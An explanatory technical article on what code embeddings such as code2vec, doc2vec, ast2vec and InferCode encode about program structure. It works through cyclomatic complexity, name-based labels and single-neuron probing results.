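# What code embeddings encode about program structure and meaning: the evidence from property classification

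## Code embeddings and the properties they are tested on

A code embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) that a model computes from a piece of source code. A one-line method and a three-hundred-line method both become, say, 384 numbers. Machine-learning algorithms mostly take vectors as input, so programs, which vary in length, have to be converted first. The conversion should also place programs that are alike in some useful sense close together. Engineers can then search a large codebase for the near neighbours of a snippet, or pass the vectors to a second, smaller model that predicts whether a method contains a security flaw or duplicates another method. *A Literature Study of Embeddings on Source Code* (Chen and Monperrus, 2019) describes embeddings of code at scales from single words of program text to whole functions and compiled binaries.

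Nobody can directly read what a code embedding encodes. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* that the meaning of an element is spread across many components of its vector, so no single number has to stand for "contains a loop". Researchers therefore take a property whose value they already know for thousands of methods and check whether a classifier can predict it from the vectors alone. How much a successful prediction shows about the embedding depends on the property and on how the researchers got its values.

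### One method as text, tree and graph

Take a short Java method:

```
int indexOf(int[] a, int x) {
    for (int i = 0; i < a.length; i++) {
        if (a[i] == x) return i;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

It goes through the array `a` from the start, returns the position of the first element equal to `x`, and returns -1 if there is none.

The first stage of a compiler splits this method into 47 tokens, the smallest units of program text, which include keywords such as `for`, operators such as `==`, brackets, numbers and names. Four of the names are identifiers that the programmer chose (`indexOf`, `a`, `x` and `i`), and the method would run the same with different ones.

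A parser then groups the tokens into an abstract syntax tree (AST). Constructs such as loops become inner nodes, and names and values end up at the leaves. Slightly simplified, with small expressions left whole:

```
method indexOf
├─ parameters: int[] a, int x
└─ body
   ├─ for
   │  ├─ start: int i = 0
   │  ├─ condition: i < a.length
   │  ├─ update: i++
   │  └─ if
   │     ├─ condition: a[i] == x
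   │     └─ return i
   └─ return -1
```

The tree leaves out semicolons and brackets because its nesting shows the same structure. It also distinguishes code that looks alike in the text. `int x` and `int i` are both a type followed by a name, but the first sits under a parameter node and the second under a loop. Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) use this kind of difference to argue for trees over pairs of neighbouring tokens in *code2vec*, the paper that introduced the best known of the early code embeddings.

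A control flow graph records which step can run after which. Its nodes are blocks of code that run straight through, and its edges are the possible jumps between them.

| Node | Code | Control can pass to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | entry, `i = 0` | 2 |
| 2 | test `i < a.length` | 3 if true, 6 if false |
| 3 | test `a[i] == x` | 4 if true, 5 if false |
| 4 | `return i` | 7 |
| 5 | `i++` | 2 |
| 6 | `return -1` | 7 |
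| 7 | exit | nowhere |

The graph has seven nodes and eight edges. The edge from node 5 back to node 2 forms the loop. The syntax tree has no such edge, so anyone working from the tree has to know what `for` means to tell that the code repeats.

### Cyclomatic complexity

The most common structural property in this literature is cyclomatic complexity. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) wanted a better way to limit the size of program modules than counting lines or pages. Counting the paths through a program is impractical because any backward jump allows infinitely many. Even without loops, the number can be very large. McCabe's example is a 50-line program of 25 consecutive if-statements, which can have 33.5 million paths.

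So McCabe counted only linearly independent paths, a basic set from which every other path follows by adding and subtracting. For a control flow graph with *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* connected components (one, for a single method), the number is

v = e − n + 2p.

For `indexOf` this gives 8 − 7 + 2 = 3. One possible set of three paths is: (1) the array is empty and the method returns -1; (2) the first element matches; (3) the first element doesn't match and the array ends there. A search that succeeds at the third element is path 2 plus two extra trips round the loop, and each trip is path 3 minus path 1.

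A shortcut for structured code is to count the decisions and add one. `indexOf` has two decisions, the loop test and the `if`, so its complexity is again 3. The program with 25 if-statements has complexity 26. Straight-line statements add nothing, so a method with a hundred assignments in a row has complexity 1.

Saletta and Ferretti (2021), who tested code2vec, doc2vec and ast2vec side by side in *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*, give a slightly different formula, e − n + p. (doc2vec is a general method for embedding documents; their ast2vec applies a text-embedding algorithm to text derived from the syntax tree.) McCabe defines the cyclomatic number of a graph with the same expression, but applies it only after adding an imaginary edge from the exit back to the entry, so that every node can reach every other. For `indexOf`, this adds a ninth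 edge, and the result is 9 − 7 + 1 = 3, which matches the other formula. Without the added edge, e − n + p gives 2 for `indexOf` and is one too low for every method.

The slip probably did not affect the data. Saletta and Ferretti say that the metric can be computed by adding one point for each of the following: the start of the method, each conditional construct, each `case` or `default` block, each loop and each Boolean condition. `indexOf` also scores 3 on this rule, provided "Boolean condition" means an extra condition joined with *and* or *or*, which is how McCabe treats compound tests. Taken literally, the rule would count both tests twice and give 5. For a `switch` with many cases, the rule gives a slightly higher score than McCabe's method, which counts one fewer than the number of cases.

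They then use the number to split methods into two classes, those with a complexity of 10 or more and those below 10. McCabe had told project members to limit their modules to a complexity of 10, and described that limit as "reasonable, but not magical".

### Structure, behaviour and names

Complexity is a structural property, which means you can compute it from the form of the code without knowing what the method is for. Behaviour is which output the method gives for each input. Either can change without the other. Changing `==` to `!=` in `indexOf` keeps the shape of the tree and leaves the complexity at 3, but the method now returns the position of the first element that differs from `x`. Adding a redundant `if (a.length == 0) return -1;` at the top raises the complexity to 4 but doesn't change any output. Alon and colleagues open with a similar example, in which three methods each loop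 over a list with an `if` inside. One reports whether the list contains an item, one fetches the item and one returns its index.

Behaviour is much harder to label than structure. Methods taken from public repositories often can't run without a database or much of a framework, and no general procedure can decide from the text whether two programs behave alike. Researchers therefore use method names as a proxy for behaviour. Saletta and Ferretti put a method in the positive class if its name contains a given word, or any word from a given set. The words they tried were "sort", "find", "search", "locate", "hash" and "crypt".

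Saletta and Ferretti, like Alon and colleagues, assume that a method's name summarises what it does. Whole names often do, and `indexOf` is a good summary of the method above. But to identify methods that search, the labelling rule checks only whether the name contains "find", "search" or "locate". `indexOf` contains none of these, so the rule labels it as a method that does not search, even though it searches an array. A method called `researchGrant` would be labelled as one that does. The definition also leaves open whether matching is case-sensitive; if it is, even `binarySearch` fails the test for "search". Name-based labels record how programmers name things, and they track behaviour only as far as programmers name consistently. Saletta and Ferretti first called these labels "semantic", but their follow-up, *Exploring Neural Dynamics in Source Code Processing Domain* (2023), uses the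 heading "identifiers-based", which is more accurate.

The follow-up also tries a label that ignores names and instead sorts methods by whether they take an array and whether they return one. The reasoning is that taking an array and returning a single element suggests a search. This correctly places `indexOf` in the many-to-one group, but it would also place a method that sums an array there, so this label too is only a rough proxy for behaviour.

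Better labels are available for programs that someone else has already sorted. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the tags that a programming-contest site attaches to its problems, such as "dynamic programming" or "greedy". Because each tag belongs to the problem, it does not depend on the names a contestant chose in the code. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these tags do not fully capture what a program does. They also use the opposite kind of label, the code's author, which a classifier can predict only from habits of naming, layout and idiom.

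### The property-classification test

The test works the same way for every label. An embedding model *f* turns a program *x* into a vector of *d* numbers, and a small classifier *g* turns that vector into a class, so the prediction is g(f(x)). The experimenter keeps the weights of *f* fixed, or "frozen", and fits only *g*. If *f* kept learning during the test, it could pick up the property from the labels, and the result would then be weak evidence of what the vectors held beforehand. The classifier can be very simple. In Saletta and Ferretti's experiments, it is a cut-off on the activation of one neuron in a network that they had trained on the vectors. Other experiments fit *g* to all *d* numbers at once.

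The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of methods that the classifier labels correctly. It is misleading when one class is rare. If one method in twenty has "sort" in its name, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time without having learned anything. Experimenters avoid this by drawing equal numbers from the two classes, so that always giving the same answer and guessing at random would both be right 50% of the time.

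Accuracy from random guessing varies around 50%. In their follow-up, Saletta and Ferretti use at least 300 methods per class. With 600 methods in all, the standard deviation of that accuracy is about two percentage points, so one classifier scoring 53% is unremarkable. They also shuffle the methods, label them by their place in the shuffled list and run the whole procedure again. These labels have nothing to do with the code, so the accuracy reached on them is the minimum that a classifier for a real property has to exceed. A property is *decodable* from an embedding when a classifier predicts it from the vectors better than suitable baselines do, the weakest of which is 50%.

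Many results come as F1 scores instead, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, recall is the share of the true positives that it finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The chance level for F1 is not 50%, even on balanced classes. A classifier that always answers "yes" on balanced classes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

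Alon and colleagues apply F1 to a different task, predicting a method's whole name from its body, and compute it over the words in the name. If the true name is `indexOf`, a prediction of `index` has full precision and half the recall, for an F1 of 0.67. `getIndexOf` has full recall and a precision of two thirds, for 0.8, and `ofIndex` counts as a perfect answer. Their model scores 58.4 out of 100 over 413,915 test methods. This is a far stronger result than 58% accuracy on a two-class task, because the model has to pick from an enormous vocabulary of names, where blind guessing scores close to zero.

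### Where these embeddings stand in time

These embeddings are old for the field. doc2vec dates from 2014, code2vec from 2018 and Saletta and Ferretti's ast2vec from 2020. In 2020 *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* still described code2vec as the state of the art in code embeddings. Saletta and Ferretti's ast2vec is unrelated to the model of the same name in Paaßen and colleagues' *ast2vec* (2021), which encodes beginners' Python programs as 256 numbers and can decode them back into syntax trees.

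*Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval* (Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina, 2026) compares 17 models released between 2020 and 2025, but not code2vec. One of its tasks is to retrieve fifty Python programs that solve the same problem as a given program. CodeBERT, a pre-trained model from 2020, got 28% of them right, while the larger version of Qwen3 Embedding, from 2025, got 99% right. Several current code embedders are built on large language models. For example, the Jina models listed in *CORE-Bench* (2026) are built on Qwen2.5-Coder.

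Older designs still work well in some settings. Fein and Fraser (2026), in *EmbeddedKittens*, trained code2vec and four other models on programs in Scratch, a block-based language for children, to suggest names for the programs' animated figures. All five beat the four pre-trained language models in the comparison. The five had some advantage because they were trained on that task, but the result shows that older designs still learn something useful when the programs are unusual.

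The input to code2vec is exactly specified, which also makes it easier to study what its vectors contain. The model receives only pairs of leaves from the syntax tree, in no particular order, each with the path that joins them. An experimenter can mask the names and keep the paths, or do the reverse, and measure how far the score falls. A large language model is trained on a huge mixture of code and prose, and it processes names such as `indexOf`, keywords such as `for`, and indentation as one stream of text, so it is much harder to tell which of these a given prediction came from.

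## What the construction of each embedding keeps and discards

An embedding can only encode information that its algorithm preserves. If the first step replaces every variable name with the same symbol, no classifier will recover the names from the finished vector. We can therefore roughly predict from the algorithms alone which properties should be decodable. This section again uses the Java method `indexOf` as its example.

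### code2vec: a weighted average of paths

Alon and colleagues call code2vec's unit of input a path-context: the value at one leaf of the syntax tree, the path to another leaf, and the value there. The path lists the types of the nodes along the way, with arrows for moves up and down. In `indexOf`, one path-context runs from the `x` in the test `a[i] == x` to the `i` in `return i`:

⟨ x, Name ↑ Comparison ↑ If ↓ Return ↓ Name, i ⟩

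This triple covers a good part of what the method does: compare something with `x`, and return `i` if the comparison holds.

The tree of `indexOf` has 17 leaves when every expression is split into its parts, not counting the method's name, which the model has to predict. These leaves form 136 pairs. Alon and colleagues discard paths above a maximum length and paths that connect children too far apart under the same node. They then randomly sample at most 200 of the remaining path-contexts per method.

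The model turns the path-contexts into one vector as follows.

1. For each path-context, it looks up a vector for the start value (s), one for the path (p) and one for the end value (t). Each has 128 numbers. It joins them end to end:

   c = [s; p; t]

2. A layer with learned weights W mixes the three parts, and the function tanh squeezes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1:

   h = tanh(W c)

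   This layer allows the same path to count differently depending on the names at its ends.

3. The dot product of h with a learned "attention" vector u gives each path-context a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

   αᵢ = exp(hᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ · u)

4. The code vector is the weighted sum:

   v = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

5. To predict the method's name, the model compares v with a learned vector r(y) for every name y in its vocabulary:

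   P(y) = exp(v · r(y)) / Σ exp(v · r(y′)), where the sum runs over all names y′

Training on 14 million methods adjusts all the learned numbers together to make the methods' true names more probable. By these formulas, v has 128 numbers, but the code2vec vectors that Saletta and Ferretti used have 384, the same as c. In that version, W presumably maps 384 numbers to 384.

In step 3, for example, if a method had only three path-contexts, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Alon and colleagues found that learned weights gave an F1 of 58.4 on method names, compared with 49.4 when all path-contexts were weighted equally. A version that picks a single path-context reached 38.5.

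Because v is an average, it does not record the absolute number of path-contexts in a method. If every path-context occurred twice, each weight would halve, each h would count twice, and v would be the same. In real code, repeating a statement also creates new paths between the copies, but twelve `if` statements in a row still produce much the same mix of paths as three. The twelve have a cyclomatic complexity of 13 and the three have a complexity of 4, which puts them on opposite sides of Saletta and Ferretti's threshold of 10.

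The cap of 200 path-contexts further hides a method's size. Twenty-one leaves make 210 pairs, so a method only slightly longer than `indexOf` can hit the cap. A method with 200 leaves has 19,900 pairs before the limits on length and width, and the model receives at most 200 of them. This does little harm to naming, which rarely requires counting a method's branches. Alon and colleagues saw no improvement from raising the cap to 300, and F1 falls only from about 65 on one-line methods to 52 on methods of eleven lines or more.

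A code2vec embedding can still carry some information about a method's size. The header stays short as the body grows, so paths that start in the header make up a smaller share of the total in longer methods, and a classifier could detect this. Alon and colleagues also note that short methods have shorter names, so training a model to predict names may lead it to separate short methods from long ones. Code2vec should therefore do poorly on complexity, but perhaps better than guessing.

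Path-contexts preserve other kinds of structure better, such as nesting, because a path that starts inside a loop and ends outside it includes the loop node. Alon and colleagues left the path-contexts unordered because they hypothesized that which ones a method contains matters more than where they occur.

The lookup in step 1 also discards the similarity between paths, which is a less obvious loss. Each distinct path has its own entry in the table, so the vectors for two paths that differ by one extra block start out no more alike than those for any other two, and only training can bring them closer. Alon and colleagues preferred the lookup to a slower network that would process paths node by node. More than 95% of the paths in their test set had already occurred in training.

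Names influence this embedding most. They fill two of the three parts of every c, and the naming score drops sharply without them. The model is also trained only to predict a name. Among embeddings whose input excludes the name being classified, this one should therefore have the largest advantage on labels such as "the name contains *sort*".

### doc2vec: predicting the words of a method

doc2vec has nothing to do with code by origin. Le and Mikolov (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, designed it for ordinary prose and tested it on film reviews, among other things. Every document gets its own vector d, which starts out random. Training then adjusts d until it helps to predict the words in the document. There are two variants.

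The first, "distributed memory" or PV-DM, predicts each word from d and the few words before it. It maximises the average log probability

(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | d, wₜ₋ₖ, …, wₜ₋₁)

over the T words of the text, where k is the size of the window. The model concatenates or averages d and the vectors of the context words, and a softmax over the vocabulary gives the probabilities. All documents share the word vectors, while d belongs to one document alone.

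In `indexOf`, `x` follows the tokens `i`, `]` and `==`, but in other Java methods the next token could be `0`, `null` or `key`, and the window doesn't determine which. Only the document vector d can make `x` more probable in this method and not in the others, so d comes to encode that this method uses `x`. By contrast, `i` follows `for`, `(` and `int` in many methods, so d adds little to that prediction. Le and Mikolov describe the document vector as a memory of what is missing from the current context.

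The second variant, "distributed bag of words" or PV-DBOW, drops the context words. Bui, Yu and Jiang (2020), in *InferCode*, write its objective as

Σⱼ log P(wⱼ | d), with P(w | d) = exp(d · w) / Σ exp(d · w′)

where the words stand for their vectors and the second sum runs over the vocabulary. Here d has to predict every word of the document by itself.

The variants treat word order differently. PV-DBOW ignores it, so shuffling the 47 tokens of `indexOf` would not change the objective. PV-DM uses order within its window, but only if it concatenates the context vectors, as Le and Mikolov did. If it averages them, `i < a` and `a < i` give the same context.

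Both variants were in use early on. *Document Embedding with Paragraph Vectors* (2015) uses PV-DBOW because it is more efficient. Saletta and Ferretti ran doc2vec with the Python library gensim, whose older documentation lists PV-DM without concatenation as the default. They say only that they applied doc2vec. If they kept the defaults, their vectors reflect which tokens occur near each other but hardly reflect the order of those tokens.

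A method from outside the training set has no vector yet. To get one, doc2vec freezes all other parameters and runs gradient descent on a new d until d predicts the method's words well. Two runs on the same method can therefore give slightly different vectors, whereas code2vec computes v directly with a fixed formula.

What about structure? Compare a loop followed by an `if` with a loop that contains the `if`:

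```
for (...) { s(); } if (c) t();
for (...) { s(); if (c) t(); }
```

The two lines have the same tokens, with one brace in a different place. PV-DBOW cannot distinguish them, and PV-DM can do so only through the context windows around the brace, so nesting depth should be hard to recover. Cyclomatic complexity, however, is the same for both lines and depends mainly on the number of tokens such as `if`, `for` and `&&`. doc2vec should be able to capture how common those tokens are.

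The vector d probably also reflects a method's length. Each token updates d once per pass over the data, so a long method's vector gets more updates than a short one's and can move further from its random start. Doc2vec does not then divide by the length, as code2vec's weights do. I therefore expect doc2vec to do better on complexity than Saletta and Ferretti expected. They wrote that a classical language technique applied to plain code was not supposed to be "particularly viable" here.

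Saletta's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence for Program Comprehension*, explains that the researchers first pretty-printed the methods, so that it would not matter whether a programmer had put spaces around operators and parentheses. Spacing matters mostly if the software splits the text at spaces. If it did so here, the "words" would be larger than a compiler's tokens. The loop header of `indexOf` would become ten words, among them `(int`, `a.length;` and `i++)`. Keywords such as `for` and `if` would still stand alone, so the clues to complexity would remain. Names would be less well preserved, because `a.length;` and `a.length)` would count as unrelated words, and the method's own name would be joined to its first parameter type, as `indexOf(int[]`.

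### ast2vec (Saletta and Ferretti): walks on the tree, turned into text

doc2vec accepts any text, so you can also feed it a text made from the syntax tree. Saletta and Ferretti (2020), in *A Neural Embedding for Source Code*, introduced an embedding built in this way, which they later called ast2vec. The thesis describes the conversion in detail.

A "word" is a node together with all its children, joined by underscores. Single nodes would have given too small a vocabulary, according to Saletta. A "sentence" is a walk on the tree. For each leaf, the program generates one random walk that starts there and ends at another leaf, and writes out the word for every node on the way. A walk from `x` in the test to the returned `i` would look roughly like this, with simplified node names:

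```
Name_ATTR_identifierx
Comparison_ATTR_equals_C_ArrayAccess_Name
If_C_Comparison_Return
Return_C_Name
Name_ATTR_identifieri
```

In the actual file, these five words are on one line, separated by spaces. `ATTR` marks a node's attributes, such as an operator or a name, and `C` marks the start of the list of children. `indexOf` has 18 leaves, counting its own name, so it becomes 18 such lines.

The walk follows the same route as the code2vec path-context above, but code2vec treats the whole path as one indivisible item, while here it breaks up into words that other walks share. Any method with an `if` that directly guards a `return` contains the word `If_C_Comparison_Return`, whatever else the walk passes through. This should make small local patterns easy to recover. It also solves the brace problem, because the children of a loop's body include an `if` inside the loop but not one after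 it.

The embedding is likely to lose the number of statements in a long block. The word for a block lists all its statements, so the body of `indexOf` gives a common word, something like `Block_C_For_Return`, while a block of twenty statements gives a word that may occur nowhere else in the corpus. Words that occur fewer times than a minimum count, five by default in the older gensim documentation, are dropped from the training data. The words for the individual statements remain, but only the block's word records how many there are.

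There were two settings for identifiers and two for literal values:

| | Restrictive option | Full option |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | every name becomes `identifier` | the name stays, as in `identifierx` |
| Literal values | only 0, 1, true and false stay; 2907 becomes `valueX` | every value stays, as in `value2907` |

Saletta trained twelve models, using each of the four combinations with vectors of 10, 100 and 300 numbers. Including identifiers made the vocabulary much larger. With vectors of 300 numbers and restricted values, the model took up 118 megabytes without identifiers and 815 with them.

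Keeping full identifiers also helped to sort programs by type of security weakness. Saletta measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items lie close to their own group and far from the others. The average score rose from 0.011 to 0.057, which is still a very weak separation. Keeping all literal values as well raised it only to 0.061, so Saletta used the model with full identifiers and restricted values as the reference.

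ast2vec is therefore not a purely structural embedding, despite its name. If the reference model supplied the vectors for later experiments, a good score on some property could come from the tree or from the names. The conversion also has no reason to spare the method's own name, which would appear as `identifierindexOf`. A label based on the name would then describe something in the input, whereas code2vec has to infer the name from the body.

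Saletta and Ferretti give conflicting accounts of what happens to this text. According to their 2021 paper, ast2vec applies the older word2vec model, but according to the thesis, Saletta trained gensim's doc2vec on the converted files. The thesis is more plausible, because word2vec on its own learns a vector for each word but none for a whole program, and the 2021 paper doesn't mention combining the word vectors.

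If the thesis is right, doc2vec and ast2vec are the same algorithm applied to different texts, so comparing them is much cleaner than comparing either with code2vec, which has a different input, network and training objective. Both produce vectors of 300 numbers. They also differ in the length of their training documents, which were whole Java files for ast2vec and single methods for doc2vec. When Saletta and Ferretti later computed ast2vec vectors for methods, they applied the model to shorter documents than those it was trained on.

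### Two meanings of "AST autoencoder"

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In this literature, the input can be a syntax tree or a vector that another model has computed from one. What we can conclude from a good reconstruction depends heavily on which input was used.

Paaßen and colleagues' *ast2vec* works on the trees themselves. Its encoder starts at the leaves and moves up. For a node with children y₁ to yₖ it computes

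vector = tanh(U₁y₁ + … + Uₖyₖ + b)

where each yᵢ is the vector that the encoder has already computed for that child. Every type of node has its own learned matrices U and its own learned vector b. The vector at the root stands for the whole program. For the one-line program `print('Hello, world!')`, the encoder first looks up vectors for a name and a string, combines them into the vector of a function call, and then takes two more steps up to the root.

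All names start as the same vector, and so do all strings and all numbers. Swapping `i` and `x` everywhere in a Python version of `indexOf` would therefore produce exactly the same 256 numbers. In example data that Paaßen and colleagues wrote by simulating ten students, several students get stuck at the same point in the vector space. Their programs have the right tree but a wrong string, for instance because of a typo, and correcting the string doesn't move the vector.

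For lists, such as the statements in a block, the encoder adds up the vectors of the items, so swapping two statements doesn't change the result. Unlike an average, a sum preserves counts, so three identical `if` statements contribute three times as much as one. The tanh at the parent node compresses large values, which makes eleven copies much harder to distinguish from twelve than one from two.

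The decoder runs in the opposite direction. From the vector, it computes a score for each node type that Python's grammar allows at that point, picks the highest-scoring type, and then computes a vector for each child. It repeats this until only leaves remain. For lists, a separate small network determines whether to add another item. Because the decoder can pick only node types that the grammar allows, its output always has valid syntax, even when it is the wrong program.

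Paaßen and colleagues trained the model on 448,992 programs by Australian school pupils, which contained 86,991 different trees. They added a little random noise to each vector before decoding, so that nearby vectors would have to decode to similar programs. They measured the error as a tree edit distance, the number of nodes one would have to insert, delete or relabel to turn the decoded tree into the original.

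| Programs | Average tree size (nodes) | Average error (edits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 beginners' course, overlapping with the training data | 27.98 | 1.86 |
| 2019 beginners' course | 24.28 | 4.10 |
| Chatbot course | 27.40 | 7.86 |
| Chatbot course, only trees of up to 85 nodes | 22.49 | 4.41 |

In the 2018 data, the median error is zero for trees of up to 36 nodes, and nearly four fifths of the programs are that small. For short beginners' programs of a familiar kind, the embedding's 256 numbers therefore hold nearly all of the tree's shape. On new courses, the average error rises to between a sixth and just over a quarter of the tree. This is about as direct as evidence on an embedding gets, because the decoder has to produce the tree rather than choose between two classes, but it applies only to very small programs.

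A second test used a linear model on the vectors to predict a student's next program from the current one. The model was trained on data from only 30 students at a time, to imitate a classroom. On the 2018 course, the error was close to that of two more complex methods that compare trees directly. On the 2019 course, it was noticeably higher for five of the 24 tasks, four of which involved large programs. These results are weak evidence that the vectors are useful, because students edit in small steps, and predicting no change also worked quite well.

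Saletta and Ferretti's autoencoders reconstruct ready-made vectors rather than syntax trees. They trained one on each set of vectors, from code2vec, doc2vec and their own ast2vec. For vectors of 300 numbers, the successive layers have 300, 200, 100, 30, 100, 200 and 300 neurons, and training minimises the squared difference between input and output.

A low reconstruction error would show only that the autoencoder can compress the 300 numbers to 30 and recover them with little loss, not that the 300 numbers represent the program well. The autoencoder also can't restore anything that the first embedding lost. If two methods have the same code2vec vector, every neuron will respond to them in the same way. But the autoencoder can rearrange the information so that a property spread over many numbers shows up in a single neuron.

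### InferCode: predicting small subtrees

InferCode also uses the syntax tree, but with doc2vec's objective. Bui and colleagues treat the tree as the document and small subtrees as its words, so the model predicts subtrees. They collect subtrees for constructs such as expressions, conditions and declarations, and add single keywords such as `if`, `for` and `while`. For `indexOf`, the list would include `int i = 0`, `a.length`, `a[i] == x`, `for` and `if`. They leave out whole loops and whole `if` statements because large subtrees recur too rarely to learn from.

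InferCode uses an encoder to compute each program's vector from its syntax tree, whereas doc2vec gives each program a separate vector and adjusts it directly. The encoder starts each node with a vector for its type and text, so names affect the result too. It then combines each node with the nodes just below it, using a small window that moves over the tree, and takes a weighted average of all the nodes with the same kind of attention as code2vec. Training makes the resulting vector better at predicting which subtrees the program contains.

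InferCode needs no labels or method names, so its vector should be less tied to naming than code2vec's. Its attention weights also sum to one, however, so it has the same trouble representing amounts. Bui and colleagues compared the embeddings by grouping 52,000 C programs into 104 classes without any further training. They scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for perfect ones. doc2vec got 0.42, code2vec 0.58 and InferCode 0.70. The order was the same for Java programs that implement ten sorting algorithms. An embedding poorly suited to counting branches can evidently still distinguish kinds of programs well.

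### What each embedding should make easy or hard to recover

The predictions in the table below are based only on how each embedding is constructed. "Hard" means that the algorithm has no direct way to keep the property. A classifier may still do better than chance by using something correlated with the property, for instance if long methods tend to use different names from short ones. "Easy" assumes that the classifier can use the whole vector, since a rule based on one neuron may miss information that the vector contains.

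For cyclomatic complexity, I expect both doc2vec and Saletta and Ferretti's ast2vec to clearly beat code2vec. If ast2vec also beats doc2vec, that advantage comes mostly from the tree-derived text. The gap between ast2vec and doc2vec should be larger for nesting depth, because doc2vec has so little information about it.

The table omits behaviour because it should be hard for all five algorithms to capture, since none of them runs the code. For doc2vec, changing `==` to `!=` in `indexOf` alters only one token in 47.

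| Embedding | What it learns from | Should be easy | Should be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Pairs of leaves with the path between them, averaged | Words in the method's name, names used in the body, nesting patterns | Size of the method, number of branches |
| doc2vec | The program text | Which keywords and names occur, rough length | Nesting depth, order of statements |
| ast2vec (Saletta and Ferretti) | Text from walks on the tree, with names in the reference model | Small local patterns in the tree, names, rough size | Exact number of statements in long blocks, links between distant parts |
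| ast2vec (Paaßen and colleagues) | Syntax trees without names or values | Shape of the tree in small programs | Names, strings and numbers; order of statements in a block; details of large programs |
| InferCode | Syntax trees, with small subtrees as the target | Which expressions and keywords occur | Number of branches, layout of the program as a whole |

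## Tests of single neurons in autoencoders

In 2021, Saletta and Ferretti computed code2vec, doc2vec and ast2vec vectors for the same Java methods and tested all three on the same labels. In this section, "ast2vec" means their own embedding. They trained an autoencoder on each set of vectors and checked whether any single neuron inside it could sort methods into two classes.

The approach comes from image recognition. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a large autoencoder on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, then tested each neuron as a face detector, using the best of 20 evenly spaced thresholds. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The best of 100,000 simple filters sampled from the training images reached 74%, and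 the best neuron of a one-layer network reached 71%. When they removed the images with faces and trained the large network again, its best neuron fell to 72.5%, so the advantage over simple filters depended on having faces in the training data.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found one neuron in a language model that could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with 92.3% accuracy. All 4,096 neurons together reached 92.88%, so the single neuron held nearly all the information about sentiment that the full set provided. Saletta and Ferretti report scores for single neurons but not for the whole vector, so a low score in their tables could mean either that the embedding lacks the property or that the property is spread over many neurons.

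### The methods and the network

The Java code comes from Allamanis, Peng and Sutton (2016), *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code*. They cloned 11 popular GitHub projects, each with more than 10 megabytes of source code, and removed overriding methods because they are repetitive and their names are easy to predict. The dataset holds over 400,000 methods. Saletta and Ferretti trained their autoencoders on its training set and drew their test samples from its test and validation sets, which come largely from the same projects as the training set.

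The autoencoder's middle layer has 30 neurons when the input vector has 300 numbers, and about 38 for code2vec's vectors of 384. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Saletta and Ferretti trained each network for 50 passes over the data and didn't tune the design, since they mainly wanted to try out the method.

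They tested the middle layer and the two hidden layers after it, 30 + 100 + 200 = 330 neurons for a 300-number embedding. They skipped the layers before the middle because they expected the compression to leave only relevant features, which the later layers would expand. The 300 neurons after the middle layer all get their input from the same 30 numbers, so they are far from being 300 independent measurements of the program. The tests also miss anything the compression discards. In the thesis, Saletta acknowledges that the autoencoder may be too simple to capture all the relevant properties of code, and that the scores depend on the embedding as well as on the network.

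### How one neuron becomes a classifier

For each neuron, Saletta and Ferretti tried ten evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation. A method counts as positive if it activates the neuron above the threshold, and negative otherwise. They measured accuracy on a balanced sample of test methods, gave each neuron the score of its best threshold, and reported the best neuron for each label.

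If a neuron's activations run from 0 to 4.5, the thresholds are 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 4.5. If most complex methods activate the neuron above 2 and most simple ones below, the threshold at 2 will score well. The threshold at 4.5 puts every method in the negative class and is right half the time, as is every threshold on a neuron that never activates. So a neuron's best score can hardly fall below 50%, and most useless neurons score at or just above that level.

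The rule can overlook informative neurons. It counts only high activations as positive, so a neuron that is active on simple methods and inactive on complex ones scores about 50%, even though reversing its predictions would give a good classifier. The even spacing of thresholds also works poorly when a few methods produce extreme activations. If nearly all activations lie below 2 and a single method reaches 40, the thresholds are 0, 4.4, 8.9 and so on, and only the one at 0 divides most of the methods.

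The published figure is also biased upward, because it is the best of 3,300 combinations of neuron and threshold, and Saletta and Ferretti chose that combination on the same sample they used to measure it. The results with random labels show roughly how much this selection adds to the figure by chance.

### The 2021 results

The table gives the accuracy of the best neuron for every label in the 2021 paper.

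| Label | code2vec | doc2vec | ast2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Complexity of at least 10 | 62% | 82% | 89% |
| "sort" | 63% | 74% | 77% |
| "find" | 63% | 87% | 70% |
| "search" | 70% | 64% | 87% |
| "locate" | 60% | 59% | 63% |
| "sort" or "find" | 59% | 87% | 71% |
| "find" or "search" | 61% | 85% | 77% |
| "find" or "locate" | 58% | 85% | 62% |
| "hash" | 91% | 71% | 60% |
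| "crypt" | 61% | 63% | 63% |
| "hash" or "crypt" | 79% | 68% | 59% |
| "hash" or "sort" | 69% | 69% | 60% |

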